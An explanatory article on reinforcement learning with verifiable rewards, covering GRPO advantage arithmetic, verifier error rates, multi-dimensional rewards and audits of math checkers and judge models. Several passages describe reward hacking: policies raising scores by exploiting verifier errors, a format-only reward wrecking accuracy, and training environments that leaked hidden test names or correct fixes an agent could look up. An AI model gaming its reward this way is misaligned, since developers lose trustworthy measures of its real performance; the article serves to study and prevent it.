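# Multi-dimensional reward signals for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

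## How training with automatic checks works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own attempts at problems. The model writes several responses to a problem, a program or a second model checks each one, and a training algorithm then makes responses like the accepted ones more likely. The check usually returns a single number, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. This number is the only feedback the algorithm receives on a response, which may be thousands of words long. A multi-dimensional reward replaces it with several numbers, each measuring a different property of the response, such as whether the answer is right or whether the reasoning behind it is sound.

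The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), takes its scores from a reward model, a network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of responses. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that a stronger signal is available when a task has an objectively right result, such as whether an answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests.

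*Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models, named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The recipe assigns a reward of 10 to a correct response and 0 to any other. Its roughly 30,000 prompts are mathematics problems with known answers and instructions whose constraints a short function can test. *Tulu 3* describes RLVR as a simpler form of earlier work on bootstrapping reasoning and on learning from code execution. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the method popular. DeepSeek took a base model, skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions, and trained it on automatic checks alone. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

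RLVR has since spread beyond mathematics and code. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes it as the basis of most open reasoning models and reports its use in medicine, science and open-ended writing, where there is often no single answer to match and another language model scores the response. Kyars, in *What is RLVR?*, adds formal proofs, tool use and agent environments, in which a model takes many actions before the outcome is checked. Developers of reasoning models also still use large amounts of RLHF, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

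### One training step

The model being trained is called the policy. Each training step begins with a prompt. For example, the prompt might ask for the value of y = 2x + 1 when x = 2, and the policy might write four complete responses, called rollouts. The policy picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so the rollouts differ. In this example, their final answers are 5, 6, 7 and 5. The verifier, which is whatever produces the score, compares each answer with the known answer, 5, and returns the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1.

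The algorithm now needs to know how strongly to encourage or discourage each rollout. That number is the advantage. The most common recipe for it in this field is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, originally with a learned reward model in the verifier's place. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

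where m is the average of the group's rewards and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how far they spread. Each rollout's score therefore counts only in comparison with the other rollouts for the same prompt. The example comes from Yamani, in *Advanced Understanding of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in DeepSeekMath*, and the arithmetic is short. The mean of 1, 0, 0, 1 is 0.5, and every reward lies 0.5 away from it. The four squared distances add up to 1. The sample standard deviation divides that sum by one less than the number of rollouts, which gives 1/3, and takes the square root, about 0.577. The correct rollouts get 0.5 / 0.577, or about +0.87, and the wrong ones about −0.87. (Dividing by four instead of three would give plus and minus 1. The formula as papers print it leaves the choice open.)

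If only the first rollout had been right, the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 would have produced advantages of +1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. A rare success is therefore reinforced more strongly than a common one. The numbers used for pass and fail don't affect the advantages. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, scores responses +1 and −1, and GRPO's subtraction and division turn those scores into the same ±0.87.

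The algorithm then updates the policy. For each token in a rollout, it computes the change to the policy's parameters that would make that token more likely at that point. In Lambert's description, it multiplies the direction of this change by the advantage, so a positive advantage raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. With an outcome reward, which is one score for the whole response based on its final result, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If the first rollout included unnecessary steps before reaching 5, the tokens in those steps also get an advantage of +0.87.

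GRPO limits how far one update can change the policy in two ways. It compares each token's new probability with its old one and stops pushing once the ratio has moved past a set bound in the desired direction, typically 20%. It also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference copy of the model, though many reasoning systems, including *DAPO*, omit this penalty. After the update, the policy generates rollouts for new prompts and the cycle repeats. In the main experiment of *DeepSeek-R1*, each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, for a total of 512 responses, and training ran for 10,400 steps.

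*Tulu 3* used GRPO's predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains an additional model to predict how much reward to expect and compares each response's reward with that prediction. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory and work of training the additional model. But with GRPO, the policy can learn from a prompt only if its rollouts get different scores.

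### When every rollout gets the same score

Suppose all four rollouts had answered 5. Every reward would equal the mean of 1, so every numerator in the formula would be 0. The standard deviation would also be 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, and all four advantages are 0. The advantages are also 0 when all four answers are wrong. In both cases, generating the four responses takes computing time, but their rewards do not change the policy.

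This problem gets worse as training succeeds. *DAPO* reports that the share of prompts on which every rollout was correct kept growing, so fewer prompts in each batch contributed to training. *DAPO* therefore keeps sampling prompts, discarding groups that are all right or all wrong, until the batch is full. With this change, the last of five additions to plain GRPO, a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 42 to 50. This was the largest gain of the five, but *DAPO* measured each addition on top of the earlier ones, so the order may have mattered.

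For right-or-wrong rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* equates the size of the update with the standard deviation of the group's scores. The update is largest when half the rollouts pass and zero when they all pass or all fail. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, which gives relatively more weight to lopsided groups, while the variant Dr. GRPO drops the division. Lambert sees a drawback either way, since the lopsided groups include the hardest problems, where only one rollout out of many is correct.

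### What does the checking

Gupta and Joshi sort verifiers into three families. One is the answer checker, which extracts the final answer from a response, standardizes its notation and tests whether it equals a reference answer. *DeepSeek-R1* has the policy put its final answer to a mathematics problem inside a box so that a rule can find it. Deciding equality is the hard part, because "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number but different strings. *DAPO* avoids this problem by rewriting its questions so that every answer is a whole number. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asks for a + b + c.

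An execution-based checker runs the response. To check a sorting function, for example, it calls the function on prepared inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Proof checkers such as Lean are also execution-based, since they process a formal proof line by line and accept it only if every step follows from the rules.

A judging model is a language model that reads the response and marks it. If the reference answer is "the current falls because the resistance rises" and a response explains the same thing in two differently worded paragraphs, no string rule would match them, but a judge asked whether the two texts agree can return a 1. It can also return a 1 for a confident paragraph that explains nothing. For this reason, DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for its reasoning tasks. In its experience, they are prone to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score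 without doing the task any better.

### False positives, false negatives and the oracle reward

All of these verifiers make mistakes, some of them often. A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi write r* for the reward the designer intends and r̃ for the reward the verifier actually returns, and define the two error rates as

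$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1).$$

The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts. It is easy to confuse with the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 responses are correct, and the verifier accepts all of them and 10% of the rest. It accepts 28 responses, and 8 of those, or about 29%, are wrong. At the same error rate, this share rises on harder problems because fewer responses are correct.

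GRPO scores each rollout relative to the others in its group, so one wrong verdict also changes the advantages of rollouts that the verifier scored correctly. In the earlier example with answers 5, 6, 7 and 5, if the last rollout had written "five" and the checker looked only for digits, the rewards would be 1, 0, 0, 0. The last rollout's advantage would drop from +0.87 to −0.5, and the update would make this correct rollout less likely. The first rollout's advantage would rise to +1.5, although its answer is the same. If the checker had instead accepted the 6, the rewards would be 1, 1, 0, 1, and the wrong rollout would get the same +0.5 advantage as the two correct ones.

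The oracle reward, r* in the notation above, is the score a perfect verifier would give. Researchers can't compute it for every response, so they can't use it for training. They can approximate it on a sample, with a more careful check or with human graders, and track it alongside the training reward. When the training reward keeps rising but the oracle reward doesn't, the policy is learning to exploit the verifier's errors.

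Whether a checker is perfect depends on what the designer wants. Gupta and Joshi observe that taking r* to mean final-answer correctness is itself a choice. If the aim is valid reasoning, a right answer reached through invalid steps is a false positive, even when the checker judges the answer correctly.

### Graded, dense and multi-dimensional rewards

There are several ways for a reward to carry more than a pass or a fail, and the literature's vocabulary runs them together.

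A graded reward can take more than two values. For example, passing seven tests out of ten might earn 0.7. *DeepSeek-R1* uses a graded reward for consistent language, equal to the proportion of words in the reasoning that belong to the intended language. DeepSeek added it because the model kept mixing English and Chinese. *DAPO* uses a graded penalty for length. In its experiments, the penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens and falls in a straight line to −1 at 20,480, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

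Density describes where in the response the scores fall. An outcome reward arrives once, at the end. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) calls the usual RLVR reward sparse in this sense, but allows for more structured rewards where parts of the reasoning can be checked. A dense reward puts scores at many points, most naturally at the end of each reasoning step. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO normalises all the step scores in the group together, then sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. Tokens in the same rollout can then have different advantages, so the pointless detour need not share the credit for the answer. A dense reward need not be graded, since each score can still be either 1 or 0.

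A multi-dimensional reward scores several properties of the same response and records the scores separately. *DeepSeek-R1* uses rules to score both accuracy and format, meaning whether the response encloses its reasoning in the required tags, but it adds the two scores with equal weight before computing any advantage. The policy is therefore trained on a single graded reward. If each score is worth 1, a right answer without the tags and a wrong answer with them both total 1, and the update treats them alike. Keeping the scores separate for longer raises the technical problem of how to normalise and weigh them.

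### Correctness, process and reliability

Correctness and process are two of the three properties often proposed as separate scores. A correctness score measures whether the final result solves the task, which is what ordinary RLVR tries to measure. A process score measures whether the reasoning is sound, either step by step or as a whole. It can also separate rollouts that have identical correctness scores. If all four answers in a group are correct, GRPO can't learn from their correctness scores, but it can learn from differences in the quality of their reasoning.

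"Reliability" can refer to either the model's answers or the verifier. The model's answers are reliable in the first sense if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 90% confidence are correct nine times out of ten. This is called calibration, and training can reward it like any other behaviour of the policy. The verifier's reliability is how far its verdict of 1 or 0 can be trusted. Rewarding the policy cannot improve this, so developers need a better checker. If they have estimated the checker's error rates, they can also correct for them or give doubtful verdicts less weight.

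Training for calibration depends on the verifier, because the verifier determines which of the policy's answers count as correct. Suppose a verifier rejects every answer written as a fraction. A policy that learns to match its confidence to that verifier's output will report low confidence in correct fractions. Its confidence will look well calibrated against the training reward, and only a comparison with the oracle reward would reveal the error.

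## What a single pass-or-fail score cannot tell apart

The case for scoring several properties of a response starts from what one score leaves out. As an argument, it runs:

1. Responses that differ in reasoning, notation or honesty can receive the same score.
2. In one update, rollouts for the same prompt that have the same score get the same advantage.
3. Some of those differences matter for what the policy should learn.
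4. So one update cannot favour the better of two rollouts with the same score.

Many different responses must share a score, since there are only two scores and an enormous number of possible responses. *STRIDE* (2026), which proposes written feedback on each reasoning step, calls the mapping from reasoning to reward "heavily non-injective", meaning that many lines of reasoning lead to the same number. Its example is the equation 2x + 5 = 13. One attempt moves the 5 across with the wrong sign and writes 2x = 13 + 5. Another skips the working and jumps to x = 3, which is also the wrong value, since x is 4. Both steps score 0.2, although they need different corrections. A finer scale doesn't solve the problem here, because 0.2 is already a graded score for a single step and doesn't identify the error.

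GRPO gives rollouts in a group the same advantage if they have the same score, because it normalizes their scores with the same mean and standard deviation. The update still changes different token probabilities for two different texts, but it weights both texts equally.

A solution can mix correct and incorrect steps, which a reward based only on the final answer (an outcome reward) cannot tell apart. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, sampled 1,000 solutions from the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B and judged each reasoning step. Of the 388 solutions with a right answer, 194 contained at least one wrong step. Overall, 18.2% of the steps in these solutions were wrong, and an outcome reward would reinforce them along with the rest. In solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct, and an outcome reward would discourage them.

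These counts are approximate. In 18 solutions every step passed but the answer was wrong, which suggests mistakes by the step judge or the answer checker. Some wrong steps are also harmless, since a model may correct them later in the solution. Still, half of the right answers contained a wrong step, which is a large share. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) raises the same problem for models that reason about images as well as text, which can earn full reward for a right answer with incomplete or contradictory reasoning.

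### Six responses to one problem

Suppose a prompt asks for 16/64 in lowest terms and for the policy's confidence as a percentage. The verifier accepts only the exact string "1/4" as the final answer. The table compares its verdict on six rollouts with three separate scores. Correctness is 1 if the answer is right in any notation. Process is 1 if every written step is valid. Reliability, which here concerns the policy's stated confidence, is 1 if the policy gives a right answer with high confidence or expresses uncertainty when it has no right answer. A dash means there is nothing to score.

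| Response | Single score | Correctness | Process | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides both numbers by 16, answers "1/4", 95% confident | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Crosses out the 6 in both numbers, answers "1/4", 95% confident | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Divides both numbers by 16, answers "1/4." with a full stop, 95% confident | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Starts dividing by 16, reaches the length limit before answering | 0 | – | 1 | – |
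| Takes 64 to be 3 × 16, answers "1/3", 99% confident | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Says it does not know | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |

Crossing out the sixes gives the right answer by luck. The same trick turns 13/39 into 1/9, when the right answer is 1/3. But the single scores for the six rollouts are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so GRPO gives the first two an advantage of +1.29 and the other four −0.65. The update encourages the trick as strongly as the valid division, and it discourages the rollout that admits ignorance as much as the one that makes a confident mistake. Because a guess might score 1, this reward favours guessing over abstaining, so some designers give abstaining a reward of its own.

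The single score also separates the first and third responses when it shouldn't. Their scores in the other three columns are identical, but the first is rewarded and the third is penalized for a full stop. Adding columns would not fix this by itself. The correctness column assumes a checker that can read "1/4." properly. If the strict string rule filled that column instead, the third response would get 0 there too, though its process score of 1 would at least give a developer a reason to look at the verdict again. The lucky response gets full marks for reliability because its confidence happened to be justified, so only the process score exposes its trick.

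Separate scores can be combined before the update. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), a judge scores several criteria, and GRPO receives their weighted sum. Three pass-or-fail criteria can produce up to eight reward levels instead of two. With weights of 0.5 for correctness, 0.3 for process and 0.2 for reliability, and dashes counting as 0, the valid division would score 1.0, the lucky trick 0.7, the unfinished response 0.3, the admission 0.2 and the confident mistake 0. A sum can still give different profiles the same reward, as DeepSeek's sum of accuracy and format does.

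### Why bad reasoning may lose anyway

The argument is about one update, and training consists of thousands. The crossing-out trick works on 16/64 but fails on most fractions, so over many prompts it should earn less than real division does. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this observation into a theorem. Let p be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. For a large group whose rewards have standard deviation σ, the average advantages are

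$$E[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad E[A \mid \text{unsound}] = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

If α is larger than β, and the rollouts don't all get the same score, the first is positive and the second is negative.

Suppose 40% of rollouts reason soundly, and that sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 30%. Then 54% of all rollouts pass, and the standard deviation σ is about 0.50. An unsound rollout that passes gets an advantage of +0.92, the same as a sound one that passes. But 70% of unsound rollouts fail, and each of those gets −1.08. The average advantage is therefore −0.48 for unsound reasoning and +0.72 for sound reasoning. Training on a single score can favor sound reasoning on average, even though the score doesn't show whether any particular response reasoned soundly.

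How well this works depends on the gap between α and β. If a shortcut succeeds on nearly every training prompt, the gap is small and training barely discourages it. If the shortcut succeeds more often than careful work, the signs reverse and training favours it. Wen and colleagues concede that their assumption can fail, because a base model may have picked up biases that happen to lead to right answers, and RLVR could then reinforce them. Experimental results are mixed on how far the optimistic case holds in practice, and *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) states the sceptical view in its title.

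By the theorem's algebra, training reinforces any feature that correlates with passing, including a notation the checker happens to accept. Wen and colleagues replace "sound" and "unsound" with "long" and "short" to explain why responses grew longer during DeepSeek's training run.

### Output noise

The full stop and the length limit in the table are examples of output noise, meaning features of a response that change its score without changing whether the reasoning solved the task. This noise need not be random. A strict string rule, for example, rejects the answer with the full stop every time. Such details can account for most of a checker's mistakes. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) traces 93.0% of one common checker's wrongful rejections to whitespace and punctuation.

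Truncation is harder to classify. Training systems set a maximum response length, and a response that reaches it usually has no final answer to check. *DAPO* warns that penalizing these responses can punish sound reasoning merely for being long. It reports that leaving them out of the update made training more stable and improved accuracy. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that this benefit shrinks as the limit grows. The benefit was smaller at 16,000 tokens than at the previous, shorter limit, and close to zero at 24,000.

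The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found instead that penalising truncated responses worked better than several ways of excluding them. At the start of training, about 40% of responses were cut off by the 8,000-token limit. With the penalty, the policy used fewer tokens and could still improve in later stages with longer limits. Early in training it mostly learned to finish in time, and after about 100 steps its accuracy on finished responses began to rise too. Truncation is therefore a real failure rather than noise if the designer wants the policy to solve problems within a token limit. Even then, a score of 0 doesn't distinguish truncation from a reasoning error.

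### Rewarding format, and reading the answer

A small 2026 experiment used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, with eight rollouts per problem. The prompt asked for step-by-step work and a final answer inside answer tags, but the reward checked only the tags. Tag compliance rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy, measured by the last number in each response, fell from 0.228 to 0.025.

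The experimenter attributes the collapse partly to saturation. Once every rollout has the tags, all advantages are 0 and training no longer pushes accuracy back up. Saturation explains why accuracy never recovered, but not why it fell. Most of the fall came in the first 20 steps, when accuracy dropped to 0.060 while rollouts still differed in format. The early updates must have favoured responses that had the tags and, for some reason, worse arithmetic.

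Rewarding answers alone raised accuracy from 0.258 to 0.335 but lowered format compliance from 0.390 to 0.062. A combined reward, with a weight of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on format, raised accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325 and compliance from 0.390 to 0.838. The experimenter had expected the easier goal to crowd out the harder one. The result favours measuring both properties, but it isn't evidence for keeping them separate in the update, since GRPO received a single weighted sum.

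Rewarding format alone can sometimes raise accuracy. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B and rewarded only correct mathematical formatting. Its average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 36.6% to 51.6%, close to the 53.0% it reached when rewarded for right answers. Nearly all of the gain came in the first 15 steps, and then accuracy levelled off. The gap was wider for an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama, which reached 30.4% with the format reward and 38.7% with the reward for right answers. Xin and colleagues think the format reward brought out mathematical ability the models already had. A half-billion-parameter general model has less of this ability, which may be why the two experiments had different results.

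The small experiment also compared three extractors, which are rules for finding the final answer in a response. The lenient rule accepts a response if the correct number appears anywhere in it, the second rule reads the last number, and the strict rule reads only the number inside the answer tags. To test them, the experimenter had the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 identify the real final answer in 500 responses, after checking that its labels matched hand-made labels in 48 of 50 cases. Precision is the share of accepted responses that were correct, and recall is the share of correct responses that the rule accepted. The last two columns give the model's accuracy after training with each extractor as the reward.

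| Extractor | Precision | Recall | Accuracy, greedy decoding | Accuracy, sampled decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct number anywhere | 0.703 | 0.964 | 0.460 | 0.343 |
| Last number | 0.962 | 0.914 | 0.320 | 0.325 |
| Number inside tags | 0.957 | 0.314 | 0.480 | 0.282 |
| No training | – | – | 0.460 | 0.265 |

The lenient rule lost precision by accepting 57 of 360 wrong responses, because the correct number can appear in a response's working even when its final answer is different. The strict rule lost recall by rejecting 96 of 140 correct responses, because the untrained model often left out the tags.

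The training results are much less certain. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, while sampled decoding draws tokens at random, as GRPO does during training. The strict rule produced the best model under greedy decoding but the worst under sampled decoding, where the lenient rule produced the best. The last-number rule, the best all-round measure of the three, produced the worst model under greedy decoding and ranked second under sampled decoding.

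This ranking comes from a single random seed, and the greedy test had only 50 problems. A score near 0.46 on 50 problems has a standard error of about 0.07, and the difference between 0.480 and 0.460 is one problem. Even before training, the same model scored 0.228 in one run and 0.258 in another on different hardware. The two accuracy columns also differ in more than decoding, because the greedy test used Claude Haiku 4.5 to read the answers and the sampled test used the last-number rule. The reversal is a good reason not to trust any ranking from this experiment or use one to choose an extractor.

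In one run with the strict rule as the reward, most of the apparent improvement in accuracy came from the policy learning to write the tags. The training score nearly tripled, from 0.100 to 0.270, while the share of responses with tags rose from 0.417 to 0.890. Among tagged responses, the success rate rose from about 24% to 30%.

### One score for several agents or many actions

A single score is even less informative in agent systems, where it may have to cover the work of several models or dozens of actions. *MarsRL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a solver writes a solution, a checking agent writes a bug report on it, and a corrector revises the solution in response. Suppose the solution is right and the checking agent wrongly reports an error, but the corrector still gives the right answer. A reward based on the final answer would be positive for every step,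 including the false bug report, so training would teach the checking agent to raise false alarms.

*MarsRL* gives each role its own reward. The solver and the corrector earn rewards for matching the reference answer, and the checker for judging the solution correctly. Before this training, adding the checking and correcting loop to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered its accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 86.5% to 85.6%. Afterwards, the solver reached 91.1% on its own and the full system reached 93.3%. Liu and colleagues did not train a version with one shared reward, so these gains can't be credited to the separate rewards alone. They did find that training only the checker and corrector raised the solver's accuracy to 90.4%, compared with 89.5% when they trained the solver directly.

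On long tasks, nearly all rollouts often fail. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, found that early in training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on simulated household chores and online shopping, 96.5% of rollouts failed and 85.6% of groups contained no success. In those groups, every outcome advantage is 0. If successes were spread evenly across tasks, about 75% of groups of eight would have none, so the successes were probably concentrated in the easier tasks.

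Human annotators and GPT-4o labelled the actions in the failed rollouts, and 72.2% of those actions carried a useful signal. In a group of eight rollouts with one success, GRPO would give every action in the seven failures an advantage of −0.35, including the useful ones. The 72.2% figure is generous, because an action counted as useful if it revealed relevant information, completed part of the task, or was merely accepted by the environment as a valid command. Zhang and colleagues gave no credit for validity alone in their own step rewards.

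Their method adds these step rewards to the final outcome. On the household tasks, it raised the small model's success rate to 92.0%. Plain GRPO reached 77.9%, so the lack of early successes had slowed its learning but not stopped it. GraphGPO, a rival method that traces credit back from successful rollouts, reached 91.7%, so most of the advantage over GRPO did not depend on learning from groups in which every rollout failed.

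## What audits of verifiers find

An audit tests a verifier by comparing its verdicts with more trustworthy labels. The auditor collects responses, labels each one right or wrong without relying on the verifier, and runs the verifier on them. The auditor then counts the disagreements, which are the verifier's false positives and false negatives, and sorts them by cause, such as an answer in different units or a missing test case.

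Labelling the responses is the hard part of an audit, because a fast and perfect labelling method could replace the verifier. But an audit covers thousands of responses rather than the millions in a training run, so auditors can use slower methods. They ask experts or a stronger model, run extra tests, or construct responses whose correctness they know in advance.

### What a fixed sample misses

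Most audits use a fixed sample of responses, but training changes what the policy writes. Suppose one early response in 10,000 is a lone bracket, and the verifier accepts it. An audit of 2,000 responses will probably miss this error. Training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, so the bracket could still become the policy's usual answer.

Error rates also depend on which model wrote the responses and how hard the problems were. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of models that judge answers without a reference answer. The share of wrong answers that one judge caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. Judges wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. No study has yet directly measured, during training, how much testing on fixed samples understates a verifier's exploitable errors.

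When a verifier accepts a wrong response, it gives it a reward of 1, just like a correct one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what the algorithm observes is in general not enough to detect these errors, so someone has to keep labelling samples during training. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes training AI agents on collective rewards, reports that its developers audited their training environments beforehand but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. One public coding environment had been returning the names of hidden tests in its feedback. Another left the correct fix in the project's version history, where an agent could look it up.

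### Rules that reject correct answers

The most detailed audit of mathematics checkers comes from Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They took 1,000 problems from each of four training sets and collected 8,000 responses from several models. GPT-4o labelled each response by comparing its answer with the reference. To check the labels, two people independently marked 1,000 examples, and their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.93. (Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect.)

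Huang and colleagues then ran three rule-based checkers on the responses of one strong reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Precision was at least 0.99 on every dataset, so an accepted answer was almost certainly right. Average recall was 0.86 for a checker based mostly on string matching. Of the two checkers that can parse mathematical notation, one averaged 0.92 and the other, Hugging Face's Math-Verify, averaged 0.93. On a set of general science questions, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58.

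Some rejected answers would be hard for any rule to match. In one example, the reference answer was π/4 and the response gave 45°, which is the same angle. In another, the reference used the symbol for "n choose 4" and the response wrote out the formula.

Recall was also lower on answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to problems that only strong models can solve, because the answers to those problems are often harder to compare. A checker that works well early in training may therefore reject more correct answers as the policy improves.

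To audit checkers without any labelling, Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so every rejection of a rewritten answer is an error. The checkers were a string-cleaning rule, Math-Verify in two configurations, and a cascade that compares first strings, then numbers, then symbolic expressions.

| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted |
|---|---|
| String-cleaning rule | 95.2% |
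| Cascade of string, number and symbol checks | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% |

Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewriting it is supposed to handle, so the percentages don't all cover the same pairs. On a shared set of 31,266 pairs, the two Math-Verify configurations still gave different results for 49.9%. Changing one setting could therefore change the reward for many correct answers.

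The cascade's errors have a different cause. It returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewritten answers, usually because it couldn't parse them, but it judged all the others correctly, so a developer would need to fix its parser rather than its equality test.

The cascade also accepts some wrong answers. Its numerical comparison ignores differences of up to 0.01%, so when the right answer is 10,000 it accepts 10,001. Xin tested it with answers that were wrong by one. It rejected all of them when the right answer was below 10,000 and accepted all the rest. The overall false positive rate in this test was 16.0%, which doesn't show that every error occurred at or above 10,000. Such errors are systematic, meaning that they depend on a feature of the prompt or response.

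Xin's audit generated these variants more often than models write them, so the error rates in the table don't apply to training. Math-Verify accepted 93% of the correct answers that Huang and colleagues collected from a real model, compared with 79.9% of Xin's rewritten ones.

### Judging models on fixed samples

Models used as judges can recover some of the correct answers that rules reject. Huang and colleagues tested several on the responses that Math-Verify had not accepted. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with no training as a judge recovered 59% of the correct answers among them, and 79% of the answers it accepted were correct. General-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to judge answers, recovered 86%, and 90% of the answers it accepted were correct.

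A hybrid verifier applies a rule first and sends only the responses it rejects to a model judge. Because the judge can't overturn an acceptance, adding it can only reduce false negatives and increase false positives, and the balance depends on the data. On DeepScaleR, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, adding an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter judge to Math-Verify raised recall from 0.935 to 0.968 and lowered precision from 0.995 to 0.986. For every 1,000 correct responses, the hybrid accepted 33 more of them and about 9 more wrong ones. On the harder Skywork-OR1 set, the same judge added 26 correct responses and about 33 wrong ones per 1,000 correct responses.

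*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AAAI conference, tested how much a judge's performance depends on what it reads and how much it can write. The benchmark has 3,989 expert-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, each with a long response from one reasoning model. Two annotators labelled each response and a third person reviewed the labels. About 45% of the responses were correct.

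The judges received either the extracted final answer or the whole response, and could output either 8 tokens or about 4,000. With 8 tokens, models that reason before deciding never reached a verdict, so a short limit can make a capable judge useless. Providing the whole response helped only a little. Under the 8-token limit, it raised the accuracy of xVerify-9B, a model trained to give verdicts directly, from 89.1% to 91.0%.

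The labels cover only the final answer, so a response that derived the right result but stated a different one counted as wrong. These results therefore don't show whether a judge that reads the reasoning can tell if it is sound.

The next table gives results for four judges that saw the whole response and had the longer limit. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from the accuracy, the recall and the 45% share of correct responses.

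| Judge | Trained as a verifier | Accuracy | Recall | Wrong responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B | Yes | 90.1% | 85.5% | 6% |
| General-verifier | Yes | 79.0% | 93.0% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 91.1% | 93.7% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | No | 81.9% | 93.5% | 28% |

Li and colleagues conclude that specialised verifiers are strict and general models are inclusive. The xVerify models fit this description, but general-verifier doesn't, since it accepted more wrong responses than either general model in the table. The published recall figures for the smallest and largest xVerify models also need caution, because they are exactly swapped between the short-output and long-output results, which looks like a copying error.

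The two audits report very different results for some of the same verifiers. Huang and colleagues found that xVerify-3B accepted at least 92% of correct answers on each of their four mathematics sets, but it accepted 57% on the mathematics questions in *VerifyBench*. The audits used different problems, responses and labelling methods, so neither figure is the verifier's recall in general.

### When the verifier becomes the reward

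Huang and colleagues then used several of these verifiers as rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, with GRPO on three datasets. The table shows scores for the best checkpoint from each run. The first two columns are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the last is accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Reward during training | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
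|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| With an untrained 1.5B judge | 57.3 | – | – |
| With general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| With the authors' fine-tuned 1.5B judge | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

Using an untrained judge to recover correct answers that the rules had rejected added 2.3 points on DeepScaleR and increased training time by 25.7%. Giving the rule-only run more computation didn't close the gap. The largest gain from general-verifier was in general science, where Math-Verify had accepted only 47% of correct answers.

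Improving a judge's accuracy on a fixed sample doesn't guarantee that it will work better as a reward. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the judge on about 20,000 examples in which its verdict matched GPT-4o's. On the fixed sample of responses that Math-Verify had rejected, fine-tuning raised its average recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. But as a reward, the fine-tuned judge did worse than the original judge, and on two of the datasets it did worse than the rule-based verifier alone.

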